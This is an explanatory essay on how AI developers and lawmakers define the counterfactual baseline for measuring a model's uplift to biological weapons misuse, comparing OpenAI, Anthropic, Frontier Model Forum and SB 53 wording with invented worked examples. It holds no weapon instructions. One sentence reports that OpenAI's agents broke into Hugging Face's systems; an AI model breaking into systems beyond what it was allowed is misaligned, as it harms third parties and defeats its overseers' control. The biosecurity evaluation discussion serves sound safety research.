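# Counterfactual baselines for measuring AI uplift to biological misuse

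## What uplift is measured against, and why the answer matters

Before they release a new large language model, the larger AI developers test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They call this help *uplift*, meaning the gain in a person's ability to complete a harmful task that comes from access to an AI model. People could read virology papers and buy laboratory equipment long before chatbots existed, so a model gives uplift only to the extent that a person gets further with it than the same person would have without it. The situation without the model is called the *counterfactual baseline* because it never happened for anyone who has the model.

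Changing the baseline can reverse the verdict on the same model. This is a practical problem because developers have tied release decisions to that verdict.

Not everyone uses "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for such trials, collects definitions that contradict each other. Some researchers count any improvement in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserved the term for help with real-world harm, and OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

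### A difference with one half missing

A particular person's uplift on a task is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is how well they do with the model and Y₀ is how well they do without it. Nobody can observe both. A student who has worked through a laboratory procedure with a chatbot has learned something, so repeating it without the chatbot won't show how well she would have done had she never used it.

Testing a person first without a model and then with one helps only a little. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), some participants wrote a plan without a model on one day and revised it with a model on the next. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) This design measures how much a plan improves on revision, but a second day of work might have improved it anyway, and no group revised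 without the model.

Researchers usually compare group averages instead of individual outcomes. They recruit a pool of people and randomly assign some to work with the model (the *model group*) and the rest to work without it (the *control group*). Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in skill and persistence, so the control group's average can stand in for the model group's unobservable Y₀. Estimated uplift is the model group's average minus the control group's. This method is a randomised controlled trial, which medicine uses to test drugs. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials on AI and warn that an average can mislead here, because policy often depends on rare or hostile users rather than typical ones.

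A laboratory trial shows why a control group matters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Everyone had the ordinary internet. Half also had leading chatbots, which the researchers blocked for the other half. Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them. Without the control group, a reader could have credited the chatbots with all four successes.

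Paskov and colleagues distinguish between *control group* and *baseline*, which are easily confused. The control group is a specific set of people in one study. The baseline is the reference point that lets readers interpret the size of the measured difference and compare it with results from other studies or years. If a developer has promised to compare its model with the tools of 2021, a trial whose control group used the internet of 2026 doesn't make that comparison, even if the control group is otherwise impeccable.

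Researchers cannot ask either group to build a weapon, so they use a *proxy task*, a safer task that stands in for a step of the harmful one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, regard proxies as unavoidable but caution that performance on them does not always predict performance on the real task. Hong and colleagues used laboratory work such as growing cells. In other trials, participants only write a plan, which experts grade. Because both groups do the same proxy task, the comparison between them is fair, but it is doubtful whether a gain on the proxy means a gain in building a weapon. Students and hired professionals also stand in for attackers, since researchers cannot recruit for attackers' motives and constraints.

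### Whose ability?

Most of this work assumes a *novice*, meaning a person with basic technical training but no specialist knowledge of weapons, though developers word the definition differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Gupta and colleagues used a similar idea to recruit participants. For biology, they required at least one completed college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or cell biology, and they excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the life sciences. The novices in these studies therefore have more relevant training than most of the population.

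Experts with doctorates are at the other end, along with well-resourced teams up to the size of a state weapons programme. Uplift depends on where a person starts, so the same model can give a great deal of uplift to the novice and none to the team. For example, an explanation of a standard laboratory technique may save a novice months. A trained microbiologist already knows the technique, so her Y₀ is high and the explanation does not raise her Y₁ above it.

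Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that a state programme can ask a model detailed questions about techniques at the edge of the field, while a small cell of extremists will ask how to acquire or produce anything at all. An answer that helps one may be of no use to the other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that states probably gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms if they have the specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories to exploit it.

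Ackerman and colleagues give three reasons for the focus on novices: low-skill actors are more likely than capable ones to attempt a biological attack, they have more to gain from a model, and they can still do substantial harm. Skill with chatbots matters as well as skill with biology. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in a person who had never used generative AI, and possibly a good deal in the same person after six months of practice. A description of trial participants that covers their biology skills but not their experience with AI is therefore an incomplete account of the baseline.

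### What a threshold does with the answer

Developers measure uplift mainly to find out whether a model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a preset level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. They could have based thresholds on other measures, such as the computing power used in training or an estimated probability of catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of AI companies, explains that developers prefer capability because it tracks risk better than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk itself.

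By May 2025, six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published slight variations on one core threshold. A model reaches it when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Frontier Model Forum says that how much help is "significant" and what the right baseline is are both open questions. Defining "significant" achieves little without a baseline. For example, a rule that a model must not double a novice's chance of success can't be applied until someone states the baseline chance.

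Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI takes further precautions when a model reaches either of two capability levels in biology and chemistry. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders may use it, and security controls while the company is still developing it. At "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Developers can also act before they are sure a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic says in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific background. Those protections include automatic filters that block a narrow class of biological content.

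Errors in the baseline do harm in either direction. If the baseline overestimates what people can do without the model, uplift looks small, and a dangerous model may be released without safeguards. If it underestimates what they can do, developers add filters to block help that anyone could have got without the model. Those filters mostly affect students and working biologists because, as Ackerman and colleagues observe, a harmless beginner and a malicious one may type nearly identical questions.

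### Three baselines and a washing machine

Baselines come in three kinds, and an ordinary household problem separates them well enough. A hundred people who have never repaired an appliance each have a washing machine that will not drain, and one afternoon to fix it. A company has built a new AI assistant and wants to know how much it helps. With the assistant, 70 of the hundred succeed. (All the figures are invented.)

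| Baseline | What people may use without the new assistant | Succeed without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date (2021) | The manuals, forums and repair videos of 2021 | 40 | 30 |
| No-generative-AI | Today's web, with several more years of repair videos, but no chatbots | 45 | 25 |
| Present-day | Today's web and every chatbot already on the market | 65 | 5 |

A *fixed-date baseline* consists of the tools or resources that existed in a stated past year. A *no-generative-AI baseline* is today's resources without chatbots and similar systems. A *present-day baseline* is everything available now except the model under test, including rival companies' products. The assistant adds 30 repaired machines in a hundred against the first baseline, 25 against the second and 5 against the third, and all three figures are correct. The first figure measures the change since 2021, while the last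 measures the difference this one product makes to a customer who could use a competitor's app instead.

A year later, the company's next assistant gets 80 people to a working machine, and the chatbots already on sale get 76 there. Uplift has grown from 30 to 40 against the 2021 baseline but shrunk from 5 to 4 against the present-day one, even though more people than ever can repair a washing machine. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a shifting goalpost, and one of the practitioners in the study by Paskov and colleagues compared it to the frog in slowly heating water. The fixed 2021 baseline has a different flaw, because the figure of 40 includes help that people would have got from the new assistant's rivals anyway.

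Work on biological misuse uses all three kinds of baseline. OpenAI measures its "High" threshold against the tools available in 2021. Other developers refer to publicly available tools without fixing a year, which suggests a present-day baseline. Hong and colleagues left the web open but blocked chatbots, so their baseline was a world without generative AI.

### Why biology needs the comparison

A baseline would matter less for some dangerous technologies, because information is not the main obstacle to them. Nuclear weapons, for example, need fissile material, which governments can guard. Biological threats start from substances that are abundant in nature, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes, so governments can't control them in the same way. Anthropic adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard reagent kits have lowered the material barriers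 further, and that a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first target. With weaker material barriers, preventing misuse depends more on the difficulty of acquiring knowledge and skill, which a chatbot might supply.

But the open web and the scientific literature already hold considerable information about biological weapons. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that a model which merely repeats that information, however accurately, is unlikely to change what anyone can do. When they assembled questions for testing models, they threw out those that a person could easily answer without AI. They make an exception when a model finds or combines public material far faster than a person with a search engine could, and count the time saved as uplift.

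A model may add a lot without revealing any secrets. Public information is scattered, and Anthropic describes an internet full of contradictory and misleading material, where no website can respond when a lab procedure goes wrong. A model could help by sorting good instructions from bad ones and troubleshooting, but testers can't tell how much this adds just by reading its answers. Getting alarming text out of a model shows only that it can produce such text. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that these exercises typically stop there, without asking what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

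A user who gets a correct answer may still be unable to act on it. Biologists call the know-how that people gain from laboratory work *tacit knowledge*, and written instructions convey it badly. Researchers disagree about how much the need for this knowledge protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely on it too heavily, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chatbot transcripts from the eight-week trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of laboratory skill was not the only thing holding the novices back.

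In the study by Gupta and colleagues, too, good text did not always come with confirmed uplift. By one of their measures, expert-quality instructions appeared in all four weapons domains, so the domains would have looked alike from the text alone. But when they compared the plans with those of people who had only a search engine, they could confirm material uplift only in the radiological domain.

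Work on uplift therefore follows a sequence. A developer writes a baseline into its safety framework, or a lawmaker writes one into a statute, and someone has to work out what the wording requires. If the wording allows more than one baseline, evaluators choose between a past year, the present and a world without generative AI. They then set up a comparison group and try to keep its members from using AI, which is harder than it was in 2023. They also have to choose the tasks, the way to express the difference and the number of participants before a trial's results can be interpreted. Many models never get a trial, so evaluators must judge their uplift from tests of the model alone. Finally, when deciding whether to release a model, the developer has to ask how much it adds to what other companies' models already on sale provide.

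## What developers and lawmakers have written down as the baseline

A developer that promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help has to define the baseline for measuring that help. A complete definition states whose ability is in question, what that person can use without the model, the date of those resources, and whether they include other AI systems. Almost no published definition covers all four. OpenAI's and Anthropic's come closest, but both companies have changed their wording since 2023, so a claim about either one's baseline is hard to interpret without a version number.

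### How 2021 entered OpenAI's framework

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) sorted a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk into low, medium, high and critical levels. At the low level, a model's information was about as useful for making a threat as existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI reasoned that such a model barely changes the status quo. This amounts to a present-day baseline, because OpenAI meant the resources people already had and did not specify a year.

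The comparison was vaguer at higher risk levels. A medium-risk model helped existing experts make a known threat. OpenAI's main concern here was that users might learn a critical fact faster than they could from existing resources, or get a more flexible explanation of how to vary a step. A high-risk model either gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, make a threat, or enabled an expert to develop a novel one. OpenAI didn't say what the assistance had to improve on, so readers had to assume it meant the textbooks and search engines in the bottom row. This mattered because the company had committed not to deploy any model that still scored above medium once its safeguards were in place.

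For cyberattacks, OpenAI defined the medium level as a set gain in an operator's productivity, such as a more than twofold time saving. It gave no such figure for biology, and it called its estimates of the levels speculative.

OpenAI's 2023 definitions of weapons risk did not specify a baseline year. Version 2 of the framework, released in April 2025, added one. OpenAI now rates a model "High" if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It measures that assistance "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The same revision removed the low and medium levels because, OpenAI said, they had played no part in how it carried out its preparedness work. The low level's definition was the only one that had named textbooks and search engines as the standard of comparison.

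OpenAI's definition gives the person without the model "unlimited" access to the tools of 2021, which implies no journal paywalls or time limits. A trial that gives its control group only an afternoon with a search engine will therefore tend to overstate uplift by that definition. The meaning of "tools" is less clear. It could cover only search engines and software, or it could also include laboratory equipment and mail-order supplies.

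The definition also requires both that the model's help be meaningful compared with 2021 and that it enable the novice to create the threat. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from one in a million to ten in a million, that would be a tenfold gain over the baseline, but few people would say the model had enabled her to succeed. A novice who could already have succeeded in 2021 would also succeed with the model, but the model would not have changed the outcome. A difference between groups in a trial is therefore only part of the evidence needed to show that a model crosses the threshold.

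The 2021 baseline can be read as either including or excluding AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so 2021 is a convenient shorthand for the world before chatbots. But a literal reading would include GPT-3, an earlier language model that OpenAI was already selling to developers in 2021, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The wording of the High threshold does not rule out either.

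### The "net new" test

OpenAI gives no reason for choosing 2021 where it sets the threshold. The closest it comes to one is a page earlier, in its five criteria for deciding which kinds of risk to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people cannot currently cause it with existing tools and resources "without access to frontier AI". OpenAI's example of existing tools and resources is those available as of 2021.

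Here the year appears alongside the exclusion of AI, which suggests that OpenAI chose 2021 as a date safely before frontier AI came into wide use, though this is an inference. The wording is a little confusing because it refers to what people can do *currently* with resources from several years ago. 2021 is also only an example here, whereas the High threshold sets it as the baseline.

The "net new" criterion is broad because OpenAI applies it to a harm at a particular scale, by a particular kind of attacker, or for a particular cost. Even if a state programme can make a weapon, the same weapon can still count as net new if a novice can make it or if it costs a hundredth as much. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed these five criteria.

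The two passages serve different purposes and don't form a single definition. OpenAI uses the net-new criterion to decide whether biology belongs on its list of tracked risks, a decision it has already made. It uses the High threshold to decide whether a given model needs safeguards before release. Only the net-new criterion includes the phrase about frontier AI. The claim that OpenAI measures its models against "2021 tools without frontier AI" therefore combines clauses from both passages into a baseline that the company may well intend but did not write.

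### No baseline at the top level

OpenAI names no baseline for its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full process of making a threat without a human. The second route hardly needs a baseline, since there is no person whose unaided performance could serve as one. The first seems to need one, because "enable" implies that the expert could not have developed the threat before. But OpenAI describes Critical capabilities in general as creating a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", so at this level it compares the threat with what has happened in the past, not with what the expert could do using other resources.

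OpenAI does not use 2021 as the reference year for every risk category. For AI systems that speed up AI research, it sets the High level at a gain equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline", when they already had chatbots. For cyberattacks, it refers to "existing bottlenecks" and gives no year. For nuclear and radiological weapons, which it studies but does not formally track, it asks whether a model could "meaningfully counterfactually enable" a threat but does not define the counterfactual.

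For the model side of the comparison, OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on what misusers might eventually get out of the model. The written comparison is therefore between an unrestrained current model and a person with the tools available in 2021.

### Two comparators in one scale

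In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It serves as the safety framework that California requires of developers and as a public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

The new document has three tiers for weapons risk. Tier 2 repeats the High definition, including its reference to 2021, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one. Tier 1, the lowest, is for models that offer minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, or that give experts minor uplift. This brings back the comparator used in 2023, again without specifying a year for it. Search engines have also changed since 2023, and in 2026 they often put an AI-written answer above their links.

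Because the two tiers use different baselines, a model can fit both. A model that is barely more useful than a 2026 search engine but far more useful than anything from 2021 fits the description of Tier 1, and it also fits Tier 2 if it enables novices to make a known threat. OpenAI has no rule for such a case, but it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The same caution would put this model in Tier 2.

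The examples attached to Tier 2 introduce further comparators. OpenAI describes help that resembles talking to a subject-matter expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to get "via open internet or manuals", but the examples don't specify which year's internet. An evaluator who relied on them could run a trial against today's web and believe that it tested Tier 2, even though, under the definition, the control group would have five years' worth of extra material. The Tier 1 examples also describe more help than "minimal advantage" suggests. They include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures, which is more than a search engine offered in 2021.

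The two documents also define serious harm differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Both documents contain the same sentence about 2021, but whether a person could already carry out an attack with the tools of 2021 depends on the size of the attack. A threat that could kill 50 people was presumably easier to create with those tools than one that could kill thousands.

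### Anthropic's world of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, uses a later baseline year and gives a reason for it. In the main table of version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, a model reaches the lower of two weapons thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table gives no baseline, but an appendix compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". The appendix assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

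This is the most complete baseline that either company has written. It specifies the person, the resources, the year (2023), the time allowed and, loosely, the budget. The time allowed affects both sides of the comparison, because someone with a year and some money can learn a lot from the open web. Anthropic's phrase "no initial specialized expertise" allows for that learning with the word "initial". A faithful test would compare a year of work with the model to a year with the web of 2023. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted only eight weeks.

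The wording in the table is "create/obtain *and* deploy", while the appendix has "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying". Under the table's wording a model has to help with the whole route to an attack, while under the appendix's wording helping with one part is enough. This affects the baseline because the web of 2023 may have been a good guide to one step and nearly useless for another. A model could add a great deal at a single step and still leave a novice no nearer to completing the rest.

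In a footnote to the appendix, Anthropic concedes that "this comparison is hard to make in practice" but says that, conceptually, the policy aims to measure risk relative to the world in 2023, so that the company can understand how much risk the current generations of frontier models are creating. This justifies using a fixed year better than it justifies choosing 2023. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, and GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude models came out in March 2023. All were online resources, but the text can be read as either including them in the baseline or excluding them. If they are included, Anthropic in 2025 was measuring the gain since the first wave of chatbots; if not, it was measuring the gain from chatbots altogether.

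Outsiders can see the baseline but not how far a model must exceed it to require stronger protections. Anthropic writes that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it keeps a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It considers the list sensitive but planned to share it with organizations such as government AI safety institutes.

The higher weapons threshold in the same version concerns state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic defines it as lifting a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. This threshold uses a different kind of reference point, the gap between two groups of people, and does not refer to tools or dates.

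Anthropic's change log for version 2.2 lists only one change, about which insiders its security must stop. If the log is complete, the phrase setting the 2023 baseline was already in version 2.1, from March 2025, or earlier.

### What Anthropic kept in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from scratch in February 2026. By May it had reached version 3.3, which revised the threshold for novel weapons to match the scenario the company fears more closely (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

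Anthropic now states its threshold for known weapons in one row of a table. The threshold is still whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The row doesn't specify a baseline. Anthropic has removed the appendix of detailed thresholds, including the old definition's reference to 2023 and its allowance of funding and twelve months. Readers can assume that "help" means help compared with not having the model, but they can't tell whether the person without it can use a rival company's chatbot.

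The missing baseline may matter less in practice than it would have in 2025. Anthropic already has protections in place for this threshold and plans to maintain or strengthen them, so less depends on showing that each new model crosses it. The omission matters more in Anthropic's recommendation to the whole industry in the same row, which is that developers should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing their models. Without a specified baseline for "more likely", two developers could satisfy the recommendation using different ones.

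The row on novel weapons does have a baseline, though an unusual one, which is a scarce human specialist. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it lets such a team do, from design to deployment, what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there are hundreds of these people.

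A footnote gives an example of what "otherwise" means: "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". For one threshold, this settles what the 2025 wording left open. The team without the new model still has AI at the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so the baseline includes anything those models could already do for it. However, the footnote is only an example, and it belongs to the row on novel weapons. The policy does not extend it to the row on known weapons, where the person of concern is a beginner.

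A third row of the same table covers AI systems that accelerate AI research. One way for Anthropic's models to cross that threshold is to dramatically accelerate AI progress. While drafting version 3.4, the company considered a case in which progress stays constant or slows, but would have been dramatically slower still without advanced AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not count. Progress has to double relative to both the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect without that help. Anthropic could hardly set a biological threshold in the same way, because it would have to wait for successful attacks to increase.

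### An undated formula and a legal exemption

Most other companies have not tied their baseline to a year. The Frontier Model Forum's shared threshold compares a model's help only with "other available resources". This is less specific than the texts of two of the six companies behind it, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both included a fixed year by mid-May 2025. The shared threshold also doesn't exclude AI, since a chatbot already on sale is an available resource in the natural sense of the phrase.

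OpenAI also doesn't specify a baseline when it describes weapons risk in its governance document, which refers to models "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" without stating how high those barriers were before.

California's legislature took another approach. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act counts expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon among the ways a model can pose such a risk. It then makes an exception for information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. (A foundation model, in the Act, is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks, which covers the systems behind today's chatbots.)

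The exception works as a baseline, although the word does not appear in it. It has no fixed year, so it shifts as new material becomes public. It excludes foundation models as sources, so it is close to a no-generative-AI baseline, and a developer can't excuse its model's output by pointing to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer. But the legislature asked whether the same information is available elsewhere, while OpenAI and Anthropic ask what a person could accomplish. A model that helps a beginner work out why an experiment failed may use only facts from published papers, and lawyers could argue about whether its tailored diagnosis is "substantially similar" to those papers. It is also unclear whether the source of a web page written with a chatbot's help is the foundation model or the person who posted it.

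The exception does not replace the companies' own thresholds, which the Act leaves developers to define. OpenAI kept 2021 as its baseline in the document it wrote to comply with the Act. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and deals with the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

| Text | Whose ability | Compared with | Date | Is other AI excluded? |
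|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta framework (December 2023), low | Not stated | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines | None | Not stated |
| OpenAI, beta framework (December 2023), high | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field; or an expert, for a novel threat | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| OpenAI, framework version 2 (April 2025), High | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to tools | 2021 | Not stated |
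| OpenAI, framework version 2 (April 2025), "net new" criterion | Whichever attacker the scenario concerns | Existing tools and resources | 2021, as an example | Yes, frontier AI |
| OpenAI, framework version 2 (April 2025), Critical | Expert, or the model acting alone | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| OpenAI, governance framework (May 2026), Tier 1 | Experts, in part | Public information or search engines | None | Not stated |
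| OpenAI, governance framework (May 2026), Tier 2 | Novice, as above | Unlimited access to tools | 2021 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 (May 2025), lower threshold | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Online resources | 2023 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026), known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | None | Not stated |
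| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026), novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Recruiting a world-leading specialist | 2023, as an example | No, the best models of 2023 are allowed |
| Frontier Model Forum, shared threshold (May 2025) | People with limited scientific expertise | Other available resources | None | Not stated |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Not stated; concerns information | Publicly accessible information | None | Yes, foundation models |

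The gaps in the last column affect what a new model is judged to add. Suppose a new model gives a piece of laboratory advice that the best chatbots of 2023 could also give but no website could. Compared with the tools of 2021, the new model adds this advice. In Anthropic's example for novel weapons, it does not, because the team already has the chatbots of 2023. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, the answer depends on whether a chatbot is an online resource. Under the Forum's formula, the advice adds nothing as long as one of those older chatbots, or any successor, is still available. California's exception does not apply, because the only other source is a foundation model.

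### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The 2021 baseline may not last. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. Its reasons concerned cybersecurity. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its forthcoming model Astra looked capable enough to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The announcement does not mention biology or the year 2021. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates to 2023, but the High threshold's baseline is one of the newer parts.

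OpenAI kept using the existing levels while it worked on the revision. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published when it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, linked to the April 2025 update of the framework. On 30 October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of the same model for approved biology organisations, and rated it High for biological and chemical risk. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports one of the results behind that rating. The model scored 85.0% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, above the company's indicative mark of 80% for High capability. A score like this compares the model with a pass mark and doesn't measure how much more the model helps a novice than tools from 2021 would.

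## Choosing between a past year, the present and a world without generative AI

Many published thresholds don't specify a baseline, so evaluators have to choose one. Their choice can greatly affect the measured uplift, as an invented example shows. A company wants to know how much its new model helps novices with a proxy task that takes several weeks. With the tools of 2021, 5% of novices succeed. With everything available today except generative AI, 8% succeed. When they can also use the chatbots already on the market, 20% succeed, and with the new model as well, 22% do.

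| Baseline | Succeed without the new model | Succeed with it | Gain | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date (2021) | 5% | 22% | 17 points | 4.4 |
| No-generative-AI | 8% | 22% | 14 points | 2.75 |
| Present-day | 20% | 22% | 2 points | 1.1 |

The *uplift ratio* is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. Suppose the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The new model needs those safeguards if the company measures against 2021 or a world without generative AI, but not against the present.

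Of the 17 points gained since 2021, 3 come from better non-AI resources, such as new papers, easier laboratory kits and commercial services. Another 12 come from earlier AI models and 2 from the new one. (As ratios, the three steps are 1.6, 2.5 and 1.1, which multiply to 4.4.)

This split depends on the order in which the models came out, so it is a poor guide to how good each one is. The new model's contribution looks small partly because it came late. Suppose it would get 21% of novices through with no other chatbot available. If the company had released it first, it would have added 13 points to the original 8%, and all its rivals together would have added only one more point.

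### Freezing a year

A company that uses a fixed-date baseline measures uplift against a past year. The main attraction is that the baseline doesn't change. The 5% in the example will still be 5% in 2030, so the company can compare models released years apart, and a rival can't shift the baseline by recklessly releasing a model. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) lists consistency and clear benchmarks as the strengths of this approach.

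Comparing against a fixed date also measures the total change, which matters most to the people who would have to respond to an attack. A health agency preparing for outbreaks needs to know how many more people could cause one now than in 2021, and has less reason to care whether a chatbot or a new laboratory kit made the difference.

A company deciding whether its own model is dangerous needs to know why more people succeed now than in the baseline year. A chatbot that taught novices nothing would still have an uplift ratio of 1.6 against 2021, because 8% of people now succeed without any chatbot, up from 5% then. If better kits and services raised that figure to 10%, the same chatbot would reach a twofold threshold. The Frontier Model Forum raises this objection more generally, noting that threats change over time and that some of the changes are unrelated to AI. The error is likely to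 grow the longer a company keeps the same baseline year.

Subtracting the 3 points doesn't always fix the problem, because the new kits may be mostly useful to people who have something to explain them. Suppose novices with today's chatbots, but only the kits and papers of 2021, would succeed 15% of the time. Then non-AI progress adds 3 points for novices without AI (from 5% to 8%) and 7 points for novices with it (from 15% to 22%). The extra 4 points appear only when novices have both the new kits and the chatbots, so an evaluator could reasonably credit them to either.

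The Frontier Model Forum also worries that a developer that holds itself to the standards of 2023 could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to continue doing so without standards that bind the whole industry. This is a serious concern about the consequences of acting on the result, but it doesn't make the measurement less accurate.

A fixed baseline year also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that OpenAI's High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, so a 22% success rate might or might not meet it.

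### Removing only the AI

With a no-generative-AI baseline, the kits, papers and services are the same on both sides of the comparison, and only the chatbots differ. This makes it the natural choice for measuring how much of the danger is due to AI. It removes the 3 points of non-AI progress that a fixed-date baseline wrongly includes in the model's uplift. Researchers can also measure it directly, as Hong and colleagues did.

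But this baseline can change. Suppose that in a few years 15% of novices succeed without AI and 30% succeed with the latest model. The uplift ratio would fall from 2.75 to 2, even though AI would add 15 percentage points instead of 14 and more novices would succeed. A reader who followed only the ratio might conclude that AI had become less of a concern.

Taking chatbots out of today's world still leaves some of AI's influence in place. Scientists and technicians have used AI to write some of the remaining papers and manuals, and perhaps to make some of the kits cheaper, so part of the 3 points may be due to AI. To construct a true world without generative AI, an evaluator would have to remove everything AI had helped to make and add whatever people would have made instead. A 2021 baseline largely avoids this problem because generative AI had influenced much less of the world by then.

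A developer could make the more practical objection that, as with a fixed date, rivals' models already provided most of the gain (12 of the 14 points). The 14-point figure fairly measures the combined effect of AI companies, but it greatly overstates what this company could prevent by acting alone.

Some work doesn't separate a past-year baseline from one without generative AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, which has no modern AI systems, with a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its example of a pre-AI baseline is a world with only the technology of 2023, but that world has some chatbots and lacks all later improvements in ordinary laboratory supplies. In the invented example, a company that treated the 2021 and no-generative-AI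 baselines as the same would be wrong by only 3 points, but the gap widens whenever non-AI resources improve.

### Leaving other companies' models in

A present-day baseline measures the effect of the company's own decision to release the model. Release raises the share of novices who succeed from 20% to 22%, so any safeguards the company adds can prevent at most those 2 percentage points of extra success. By mid-2025 several developers had adopted some version of this baseline. Meta counted other frontier models among the existing tools, and Microsoft counted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

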